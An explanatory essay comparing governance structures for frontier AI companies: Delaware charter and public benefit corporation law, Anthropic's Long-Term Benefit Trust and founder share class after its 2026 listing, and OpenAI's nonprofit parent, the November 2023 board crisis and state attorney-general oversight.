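# Trust-based and Federal Reserve-style charters for frontier AI companies

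## Who controls a company, and what a charter can change

Frontier AI companies develop artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The leading American ones, including Anthropic and OpenAI, raise money from investors who expect a return, and their decisions can help or harm many people who own no shares. Several proposals, and a few existing arrangements, try to make these companies answer to the public as well as to investors. Some have a trust elect directors. Others would follow the model of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, where private banks own stock but public appointees hold the deciding votes.

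Most of these ideas work by changing a company's charter. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, creates the company and sets its purpose, its classes of shares and their voting rights. Anthropic noted in 2023, when it described its governance, that most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, as it did. Delaware law therefore sets most of the limits on what a charter can do.

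### Shares, directors and officers

Under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, any person, resident or not, can form a corporation by filing a charter with the state. The charter has to give a purpose, but "any lawful act or activity" is enough, and no official decides whether the business is a good idea.

A share is a unit of ownership that ordinarily gives its holder a vote and a claim on the company's profits. Unless the charter provides otherwise, stockholders are not personally liable for the company's debts except because of their own conduct, so an investor can usually lose no more than the price of the shares.

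Stockholders own the company, but under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors runs it. Directors must be human beings, and they normally decide by majority vote of those at the meeting. The board picks the chief executive and oversees the other officers, and the officers hire and manage everyone else.

The bylaws rank below the charter and cannot contradict it. They cover matters like meetings, the size of the board and officers' titles. It matters whether a protection for the company's mission is in the charter or the bylaws, because stockholders can vote to change the bylaws without the board's agreement, and no charter can take that power from them. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the board must first adopt a resolution proposing a charter amendment, and then holders of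 a majority of the outstanding stock must approve it. Neither the board nor the stockholders can therefore amend the charter against the other's will, according to Open Casebook, a collection of law teaching materials.

That majority is of all outstanding stock, not just the votes cast, so low turnout makes it harder to reach. If holders of only 60 percent of the shares vote, more than five in six of those shares must favour the change.

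### How votes become control

Stockholders elect directors at an annual meeting, and if a company fails to hold one, any stockholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order it. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority. Suppose a company has 100 shares and five board seats, and one investor holds 51 shares. Each of that investor's five candidates gets 51 votes and each rival gets at most 49, so the holders of the other 49 shares elect nobody. A charter can allow cumulative voting, which lets holders concentrate all their votes on a few candidates. The minority could then fill two of the five seats.

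The majority can also remove directors between elections without giving a reason. The main exception is a staggered board, whose members come up for election in different years. Stockholders need cause to remove these directors unless the charter says otherwise. If the board has three groups of directors, a new majority holder has to win two annual elections before controlling it.

Nearly all of this is a default, and founders who want a different balance of power can write one into the charter. The simplest change is to give some shares more than one vote. If 10 of a company's 100 shares carry ten votes each, their holders cast 100 of the 190 votes and control the outcome with a tenth of the stock. Lawyers call this a dual-class structure. The ratio can be much higher than ten to one. At Anthropic, a single share held for the founders carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters,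 according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

A charter can also give one class of stock the right to elect some or most of the directors, and only holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. The class can have little or no claim on profits. An amendment that would weaken the class's powers normally needs a separate majority vote of its holders. Founders can use such a class to install a mission guardian, a person or body with legal power inside a company to put its mission ahead of investors' wishes.

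A charter can give some directors more votes than others on board decisions. It can also make a provision depend on an outside event, including a decision by a named person or body, as long as it spells out how the event affects the provision. For example, a guardian's powers could grow on a fixed date or after the company has raised a certain sum.

Delaware's definition of a controlling stockholder takes account of these possibilities. It includes anyone who has a majority of the votes, the right to choose most of the board, or a third of the votes together with authority over the management, so someone who owns almost none of a company can still control it.

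### Harm that falls on other people

Directors owe the company and its stockholders fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to look after someone else's interests. The two main duties are care, which requires directors to inform themselves before deciding, and loyalty, which forbids self-dealing and bad faith. A charter can free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, bad faith or knowing breaches of the law.

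The Delaware case *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, decided in April 2024, tested how far these duties reach. A Meta stockholder argued that directors should treat stockholders as investors in many companies, who lose when one company profits by damaging the rest. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit. According to Kramer Levin's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta*, the court held that directors owe duties to stockholders as investors in that particular company and need not protect their other investments. If directors need not consider harm to those investments, they certainly need not consider harm to strangers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) calls the result unsurprising but raises the concern that the opinion's broad wording casts doubt on the discretion boards already have to consider such harm.

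Economists call costs of this kind externalities, meaning effects of a transaction on people who took no part in it, such as the smoke a factory's neighbours breathe. In its 2023 account, Anthropic argued that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, while the general public has no contract to bargain over. The larger the externalities, the worse ordinary corporate governance is likely to serve the public. Anthropic thought AI's externalities could be larger than any before, and that law and social norms had not yet caught up.

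The company disclosed part of this to investors in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that this was a governance issue, not an ordinary technology risk. Anthropic also told investors that it could not assure them it would achieve its stated purpose, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

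An example with invented figures shows why stockholders' interests can conflict with everyone else's. Suppose the board of a company worth $1.5 trillion is considering releasing a model early. The release has a 90 percent chance of adding $200 billion to the company's value and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that wipes out the company and leaves outsiders with $5 trillion in uncompensated losses. On average, stockholders gain 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,500, or $30 billion, and outsiders lose 0.1 × 5,000, or $500 billion. A board that counts only the stockholders' return would approve the release. Stockholders are not liable for the company's debts, so they can lose at most $1.5 trillion, however large the disaster.

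The two interests do not always diverge. Anthropic says that public benefit and commercial success point the same way for most day-to-day decisions, and that safety research depends on commercial revenue. The company has an obvious reason to take that view, but it is plausible for ordinary product decisions, where customers punish bad work. It is harder to defend for rare, very large harms.

### The Delaware public benefit corporation

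A Delaware public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and at least one public benefit named in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduced negative one, on some group other than stockholders as such. The effect can be artistic, religious, medical or scientific, among other kinds. Anthropic is a PBC. OpenAI became one in October 2025, with its nonprofit keeping a stake, according to Jia's *The LLM Public Offering*.

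The statute does not specify how much profit a board should give up to avoid a given amount of harm, and the test for directors is lenient. A director who is informed and has no conflict of interest satisfies the duty to balance unless the decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict. A board that delays a model for another month of safety testing would pass this test. A board that read the same risk assessment and released the model on schedule would very probably pass too.

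Directors who get the balance wrong also face little personal risk. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance by a director without a conflict of interest does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for the purpose of a damages waiver. If the charter contains such a waiver, that director owes no damages, and a plaintiff can only seek a court order against the decision.

PBC status reliably protects a board that passes up profit for the sake of other people, since stockholders can no longer treat that choice as a breach in itself. Anthropic also describes the benefit as legal latitude, and says that PBC status does not make directors accountable to anyone new. Anthropic makes this point to argue for adding a trust, but the statute supports it.

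A PBC must also give its stockholders a report at least every two years. The report must include the objectives the board has set for the public benefit and for the people affected, the standards the board has chosen to measure progress, factual information on results, and an assessment of the company's success. The law does not require the company to publish the report or have an outsider check it, although the charter or bylaws may require either.

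Enforcement belongs to stockholders alone. A director has no duty under the public benefit provisions to the people affected or to those the public benefit should reach, so someone harmed by an AI model who owns no shares cannot sue to enforce the balance at all. (They may have an ordinary claim for injury, which is a different lawsuit.) Even stockholders need a minimum holding, alone or as a group, on the day they file:

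- In a company without listed shares, they need 2 percent of the outstanding stock.
- In a company listed on a national exchange, they need either 2 percent or stock with a market value of at least $2 million, whichever is less.

For a large listed company, the $2 million test matters more because a 2 percent stake is worth far more than $2 million. Anthropic set its offer price at $83 a share in November 2026, ahead of a Nasdaq listing, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*. At that price, a $2 million stake is about 24,100 shares. WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* gives the company's value at the offer price, and 2 percent of that would be $30 billion, or 15,000 times as much. The number of shares needed changes with the market price, and at $100 a share it would be 20,000. The 2 percent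 test would be easier for plaintiffs to meet only in a listed company worth less than $100 million.

Going public therefore makes a suit far easier to bring. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion in a private funding round, so a 2 percent stake was worth $18 billion. Few shareholders could have met that threshold without the company's largest backers. A pension fund or a wealthy individual can own $2 million in shares, and small investors can pool theirs to reach that amount.

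It is still a higher bar than other companies' stockholders face. Open Casebook notes that for an ordinary Delaware corporation, the law sets no minimum holding for a derivative suit, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf, so a single share can be enough. PBC stockholders must meet the $2 million or 2 percent threshold as well as the usual conditions for such a suit. One of these is that they must generally have held stock when the board made the decision they are challenging, so an outsider harmed by the decision generally cannot buy shares afterwards and sue over it.

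The form is also fairly easy to leave. Until 2020 a company needed the votes of two-thirds of its outstanding shares to become a PBC or to stop being one. Amendments that year cut this to a simple majority and abolished dissenting stockholders' appraisal rights, which let them have a court set a fair cash price for their shares (Micheletti, *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations*, 2020). The amendments took effect on 16 July 2020 (Potter Anderson, *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations*, 2020).

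Lawmakers lowered the voting requirement to draw more companies into the form, but the change also made it easier to leave. A board resolution and a majority of the outstanding votes will turn a PBC back into an ordinary company. A group that holds most of the votes and has a willing board can do this without other shareholders. A charter can guard against this by requiring a larger vote, and under Delaware law only that same larger vote can remove the requirement.

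### Purpose trusts, nonprofit parents and federal charters

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for the benefit of particular people, while trustees of a purpose trust manage it to achieve a purpose (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). A business owner might want a purpose trust because the people making the decisions do not gain directly from higher profits (Oregon State Bar, 2025). Delaware's statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, provides for an "enforcer", whom the trust document or a court appoints to hold the trustees to the purpose. By default, a person with only a general public interest cannot ask the court to appoint one.

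A nonprofit parent is a corporation without stockholders that controls a for-profit company by holding its shares or the right to appoint its directors. Nobody may take the parent's surplus as private profit. State attorneys general can go to court to protect the parent's charitable assets, a power the PBC statute doesn't give to any public official.

A federal charter is a licence from the national government to exist as a company. US companies normally get their charters from a state. Congress can attach conditions that companies do not face when they incorporate in Delaware, such as board seats for public appointees or a cap on profits, and stockholders cannot vote those conditions away.

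### Four questions for comparing the models

The arrangements differ in many details, but four questions bring out most of what matters:

- Who chooses the directors? A board tends to follow whoever can replace it. In a plain PBC that is the stockholders, in proportion to their votes.
- What must the directors weigh? The answer may be the stockholders' return alone, the three-way PBC balance, or a public purpose that comes first.
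- Who can take them to court? A duty that nobody outside the company can enforce depends heavily on the directors' own goodwill.
- Who can change the rules? A guardian whose powers the owners can vote away holds them only for as long as the owners agree.

There are four positions on these questions. Anthropic's founders and lawyers chose a purpose trust that elects most of the board. OpenAI's structure relies on a nonprofit parent overseen by state officials. Supporters of a Federal Reserve-style charter would leave ownership or funding private, give public appointees the deciding votes and limit private profit. Others would keep ordinary investor or founder control and rely on regulators, courts and legislators to deal with the harm.

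## The case for a trust that elects the board: Anthropic

Anthropic incorporated as a public benefit corporation in 2021 and set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Its directors already had legal permission to weigh the public interest against profit. But only stockholders could elect, remove or sue them, so the only people who could hold directors to the public interest were those who might lose money if directors served it.

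### The designers' argument

Three lawyers helped Anthropic design the Trust: John Morley, a professor at Yale, and David Berger and Amy Simmerman of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. According to Morley and colleagues, the founders believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. They wanted a structure that would commit the company to its mission and still let investors make money.

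In its 2023 statement, Anthropic added that directors are often paid in stock, which gives them another reason to favor stockholders' financial interests. Directors can lawfully vote to delay a profitable model, but stockholders can vote them out at the next annual meeting.

Under the Trust, most of Anthropic's directors would have to satisfy trustees who can elect and remove them and have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic had extreme events in mind and did not expect trustees to interfere in ordinary commercial strategy. One of its examples was making sure that leaders have an incentive to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even when being first to market would pay better.

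The argument is strongest for decisions like the hypothetical release described earlier, which earned stockholders $30 billion on average and cost outsiders $500 billion. Trustees who own no stock have no reason to prefer the $30 billion, but it is less clear what makes them care about the outsiders. The Trust's purpose mirrors the company's, so trustees have a legal duty to consider the people Anthropic affects, but those people cannot enforce that duty. Morley and colleagues write that the trust agreement allows enforcement by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The design therefore takes power over the board away from investors without giving any to the public, so much depends on who the trustees are.

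### How the Trust works

The Trust's power comes from Class T shares, which only the Trust holds and which give it the right to elect and remove a set number of directors. Anthropic amended its charter to create the class when it closed its Series C funding round in 2023. The shares have almost no financial value.

The designers phased this right in. The Trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised certain sums, and Anthropic promised it a majority within four years regardless of fundraising. Anthropic said it went slowly because it wanted room to correct an experimental design, and because it thought companies run better with few stakeholders when they are young and affect society more as they mature. It also created a board seat for investors in the Series C and later rounds to fill.

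There are five voting trustees when the Trust is full. (A Delaware trust institution also serves as administrative trustee, with narrow duties that keep the arrangement under Delaware law.) Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search:

- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
- Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the Trust
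- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended
- Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US

Since then, sitting trustees have elected new ones. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but the trustees make the decision. Terms last one year, so each trustee needs the others' support every year to stay. Trustees hold no equity (Anthropic, 2026), so the company cannot pay them in shares as it might pay a director.

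The Trust receives advance notice of certain board actions that could significantly change the company or its business. Trustees can also request any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or where the cost would be clearly unreasonable for what the Trust would gain. These rights do not include a veto, but trustees can object to a planned action or, if the notice comes early enough, replace their directors before the board votes.

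The Trust also has no direct authority over staff. "The LTBT could not remove the CEO or President," an Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in December 2023. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* gives the same interpretation of the 2026 prospectus. To replace the chief executive, the trustees would have to fill the board seats they control with directors who agreed, and those directors would have to win a board vote.

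After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and reversed itself within days, Anthropic's investors and clients asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. Hadfield's answer better fits how the Trust works. Having to act through the board makes a sudden dismissal less likely, but determined trustees could still bring one about once they had elected their full set of directors.

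### What the Trust has done

The trustees have been slow to use their main power. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety commitments, wrote in an update to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the Trust's share of the board would rise to two of five seats in July 2024 and three of five that November. The Trust did not have a majority of sitting directors until April 2026, about 17 months after it became entitled to one. It lost that majority on 22 May, when Jay Kreps, one of its directors, left the board.

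This explains why reports differ on whether the Trust elects three directors or four. The original plan was three seats out of five. The board has since grown to seven seats, and loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, lists them from the charter in force in early October:

- Common stockholders elected two directors, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president.
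- Preferred stockholders, the class that venture investors usually hold, elected Yasmin Razavi.
- The Trust had four seats. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three, and the fourth was vacant.

The Trust is therefore entitled to four of the seven seats, but in October it had filled only three. That left three Trust directors facing three others, and the charter let the chief executive, whom the board was meant to oversee, break a tie. The trustees could have ended this by electing a fourth director. They may have had trouble finding a suitable candidate, but a delay of more than four months does not suggest that they were eager to take control.

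The Trust's membership has also changed, and by October 2026 only Shah remained of the first five trustees. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* names the other trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, who joined in July; and Stubbs, a former dean of science at Harvard, who filled one of two vacancies. Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and led it through the 2008 financial crisis. Daniela Amodei said his judgment would help Anthropic anticipate how AI will affect workers and economies.

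These are accomplished people, but unlike Christiano, none of them made a career in AI safety, the first field on Anthropic's own list of expertise for trustees, though Stubbs has written about how hard it is to reproduce research that relies on AI models. thezvi concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The criticism has some force, because the designers justified the Trust by pointing to catastrophic risks, and trustees without technical experience will have to judge those risks largely on information from the company.

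The Trust also advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risks and effects on society, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Trustees reportedly advised on the limited release of one model, but management was free to ignore their advice. As far as is publicly known, the Trust has never removed a director, so nobody has yet seen how Anthropic would respond.

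### What changed with the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put growing pressure on the company's governance. The largest change came before any public investor had bought a share. According to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), the first draft of Anthropic's prospectus gave the founders no special share and left control with the Trust, but a later amendment added a special share for the founders.

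The company now has five classes of common stock:

- Class A is the stock that the public can buy. Each share has one vote, and all of them together have 49.9 percent of the vote on general matters.
- Class N gives its holders, who include Google and Amazon, a financial stake but no vote except where the law requires one. The shares generally turn into Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.
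- Class F is a single share with 50.1 percent of the general vote and no claim on profits. A company called Founder LLC holds it for the seven co-founders.
- Class E is for other employees. It carries votes on a few matters and no claim on profits. thezvi reports that employees hold it almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.
- Class T is the Trust's single share. It elects and removes the Trust's directors, and it generally has no other vote and no claim on profits.

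Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the voting weight of the founders' Class F share adjusts so that it always comes to 50.1 percent of the total. Anthropic can therefore issue new stock without diluting the founders' vote. If 10 billion Class A shares could vote, the Class F share would count for about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic then issued another 2 billion Class A shares, the Class F share would count for about 12.05 billion.

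Each founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses the share. A majority normally decides, though some decisions need more, so Dario Amodei cannot direct the share alone. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share generally follows the split among Class A votes, provided there is a quorum. Seven founders can tie only if someone abstains, but six or four could tie even with everyone voting, so ordinary stockholders may gain some influence as founders leave.

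Anthropic told investors that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, which weakens their personal motive to put profit first, but they also run the company. Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, said that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves" in The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

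The founders' vote has no fixed end date. If the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without payment. The founders could keep their majority for about 18 months after their number fell below three. Class E expires with Class F.

After that, Class A holders would elect the directors not chosen by the Trust, and the board would split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, KSL reports. The staggering would make little difference to control as long as Class T survived, because an outside buyer could win only three of the seven seats anyway. If Class T had also ended, the staggering would matter because the buyer would have to win two annual elections to control the board. The directors would still have to balance profit with the public benefit purpose.

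The Trust also affects how Nasdaq treats the company. Because one holder elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" and does not need an independent nominating committee. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the committee. Anthropic gave outsiders the power to choose directors to make the board more independent of people with a stake in the company, but this arrangement also allows a founder to help nominate directors.

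### Who wins when they disagree

The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each of them at the end of September 2026, or 1.70 billion in total. SmartAsset values the company at about $1.5 trillion, which implies roughly 18 billion shares at the offer price of $83. On these figures, the founders own a little over 9 percent of the company. If every share were Class A, their holdings would add 4.7 points to the 50.1 percent, giving them about 55 percent of the general vote.

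The founders' share of the votes is probably a little higher than 50.1 percent, because Class N shares do not vote and the 18 billion total includes shares that do not exist yet. If a quarter of the total could not vote, the founders would have about 56 percent. Their listed holdings include some stock options, which slightly lowers their share. Since 50.1 percent already wins any simple-majority vote, the difference would matter mainly if a vote needed a larger majority or the founders disagreed among themselves.

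Members of the public have much less than 49.9 percent. Anthropic's offering included 980 million shares, about 3 or 4 percent of the general vote. Employees and earlier investors hold most of the rest.

The table shows who prevails if the founders, the Trust and the public shareholders all want different things. It assumes that Delaware's default rules apply where the charter does not change them, and that each director sides with whoever elected them.

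| Decision | What it takes | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Electing or removing the three directors outside the Trust's seats | A general stockholder vote | The founders |
| Electing or removing the Trust's four directors | The Class T share | The Trust, although the founders can contest one seat |
| Passing a stockholder proposal | A general stockholder vote | The founders |
| Changing the bylaws | A general stockholder vote or, if the charter allows it, a board vote | The founders, within the limits of the charter |
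| Selling the company or amending the charter | A board vote and a stockholder vote | Nobody alone: the founders can block it, and so can four Trust directors |
| Delaying a model or dismissing the chief executive | A board vote | The Trust's directors if all four seats are full, otherwise the founders' side |

Public holders do not win any of these contests. They can influence the result when Founder LLC is deadlocked, and they would normally have a separate vote on a charter amendment that weakened Class A. Before the listing, preferred investors filled a board seat of their own. Libnanews reports that stockholders, including Founder LLC, now elect all the directors outside the Trust's seats, so the founders can decide who fills that seat too.

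Most of the Trust's power over the founders depends on its fourth seat. Suppose the chief executive wants to release a model and the Trust's directors want to wait. If all four seats are filled, the Trust's directors win by four votes to three. If one is empty, the vote is tied three to three, and the motion to wait fails even if no one uses a casting vote.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied Anthropic's structure, told The Irish Times that a board committee controlled by the founders can help to overrule one of the Trust's four appointments. Fried said that the changes "watered down" the Trust's authority without fundamentally altering how the company is governed. That seems too mild, because if the committee and whoever else must join it reject the Trust's choice, the Trust freely fills only three of the seven seats. The Trust could still prevent a hostile takeover of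 the board, but it could not be sure of outvoting the founders on the kind of decision it was set up for.

### Whether anyone can overrule the Trust

In 2024, before the listing, Stein-Perlman raised the more basic objection that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

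One objection to the Trust is that a large enough group of stockholders could strip the trustees of their powers in the middle of a dispute. Morley and colleagues, who designed the Trust, describe three ways to make important changes to it. The trustees can agree on changes with the stockholders. Until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board, the trustees could also agree on changes with the company's directors. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders can make changes without the trustees. Stein-Perlman did not know how large the supermajority had to be, because Anthropic had not published the figure.

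Stein-Perlman later found the thresholds in the company's charter and discussed them in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The charter required 75 percent of the voting stock at first and 85 percent later, with an alternative route that relied on separate votes by particular groups of holders. He had also worried that the clause letting stockholders enforce the Trust was a loophole. An independent adviser told him that it was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the Trust broke its own rules, which eased most of his concern.

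The designers answered the main objection by describing the Trust as an experiment. They thought a first attempt would probably contain mistakes, so someone other than the trustees had to be able to correct it. They also designed the majority required for an override to rise as the Trust's power grew. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, go further and see the override as a sensible safeguard for investors against guardians who do harm.

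An 85 percent threshold is also a real obstacle, since holders of a little more than 15 percent can block the change. It would protect the Trust well against a few angry investors, but less well in the situation that matters most. If trustees tried to stop a very profitable release, nearly every stockholder would lose money at once and have an unusually strong reason to vote together. The trustees would know this in advance and might decide not to try.

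Anthropic had amended its charter by October 2026, and loops found nothing in the new version that let stockholders override the Trust. The charter allowed Class T to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes. loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. The trustees hold their share under that agreement, so anyone able to rewrite it could replace them or dissolve the Trust.

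The listing added a way to overrule the Trust without outside investors. According to thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders can do this together with employees but not alone. The votes they need belong mainly to employees who have pledged shares to charity. Those employees have less to gain from a high share price than most stockholders do, and they may care more about the mission. But they also work for the founders, and at OpenAI in 2023, staff pressure helped bring back the chief executive whom the board had dismissed.

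It is harder to tell whether the old override by investors survived, since the trust agreement is private. If it did, the founders' power to stop it depends on how the votes are counted:

- If the count includes the Class F share, nobody can reach 85 percent without the founders, because everyone else together has 49.9 percent. The founders would need about 70 percent of the Class A votes to reach it themselves.
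- If the count includes only ordinary shares, the founders' 9 to 13 percent would fall short of the 15 percent needed to block a change, and a nearly united group of investors could act against their wishes.

After the founders leave, their share and the employees' votes would both lapse, ending the override that depends on the two together. The Trust would keep its right to elect most of the board, so it would probably be strongest once the people who created it no longer run the company.

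## The case for a nonprofit parent watched by state officials: OpenAI

Only Anthropic and groups of its long-standing stockholders can sue to make Anthropic's Trust serve its purpose. OpenAI's structure gives that job to public officials. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California can take the charity to court if it abandons its mission.

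### Why a charity at the top could work

Unlike a PBC's directors, a charity's directors owe their loyalty to its charitable purpose and don't have to balance it against stockholders' returns. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. If the charity's directors also choose the company's board, investors can influence that board only through people whose legal duty is to the charitable purpose.

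The people a charity serves can rarely sue it, so state law assigns an official to act for them. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents a Delaware nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general also supervises charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California. Either official can sue without owning shares.

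Charity law also protects the nonprofit's property, including its control of the company. Directors cannot freely hand that control to investors, and a state official can object if they try, as Pennsylvania's attorney general did when the trust that controlled Hershey planned to sell the chocolate company. When Anthropic's founders gave themselves a special share in 2026, no charity's property was at stake for an official to defend.

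### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI's founders, including Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk, set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. Musk gave about $38 million. Donations fell far short of the founders' hopes, and training large models required much more computing power than the nonprofit could afford.

In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft put in $1 billion that year, and its total had passed $13 billion by late 2025, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*.

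The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, and its directors chose their own successors. Investors had no vote.

### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's board had six members in November 2023. Altman was the chief executive, Brockman was the president and chaired the board, and Sutskever was the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Any four of them could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors.

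On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that night. Microsoft learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did.

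By Saturday, investors were pressing the directors to reverse their decision. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, so many employees stood to lose a lot of money. A senior executive told them in a memo that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's safety practices, which gave them little reason to support it.

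Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The directors replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Around midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new research group.

On Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors brought Altman back and resigned. The signers said Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Sutskever also signed, and publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal.

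Late on Tuesday 21 November, the directors agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board.

A law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required dismissal. Altman then rejoined the board. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led a team on controlling very capable AI, left the company that May. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and went to Anthropic. Murati left in September.

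The directors had all the legal power they needed, and no court or stockholder overruled them. They lost because the staff could resign, and because Microsoft supplied the computers, had a licence to use the models and could hire everyone who left. Legal control over a company gives a charity much less power if the people and equipment can go elsewhere within days.

The directors also handled the dismissal badly. Toner said in 2024 that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about safety processes. If they had said so on the first day, some employees might have hesitated to sign the letter, although the share sale and Microsoft's offer would still have given them reasons to sign. The directors may also have been wrong about Altman, and Fried and Reiter favour letting investors override a guardian because of that kind of risk.

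### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review on 9 October that year and hired an investment bank, Moelis, to analyse the deal. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, conducted his own investigation.

Nonprofits and labour leaders urged Bonta to act in April 2025. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) argued that OpenAI had let its charitable assets go to private profit. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said the petition "advances serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. By then OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Jennings credits the change to pressure from both attorneys general, and the timing supports that.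 This is the best evidence for the model, because two officials who owned no stock changed who would control one of the world's most valuable private companies.

Both officials let the revised plan go ahead in October 2025. The subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received a 26 percent stake, worth around $130 billion according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), and Microsoft held roughly 27 percent. The officials also let OpenAI drop the profit caps, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

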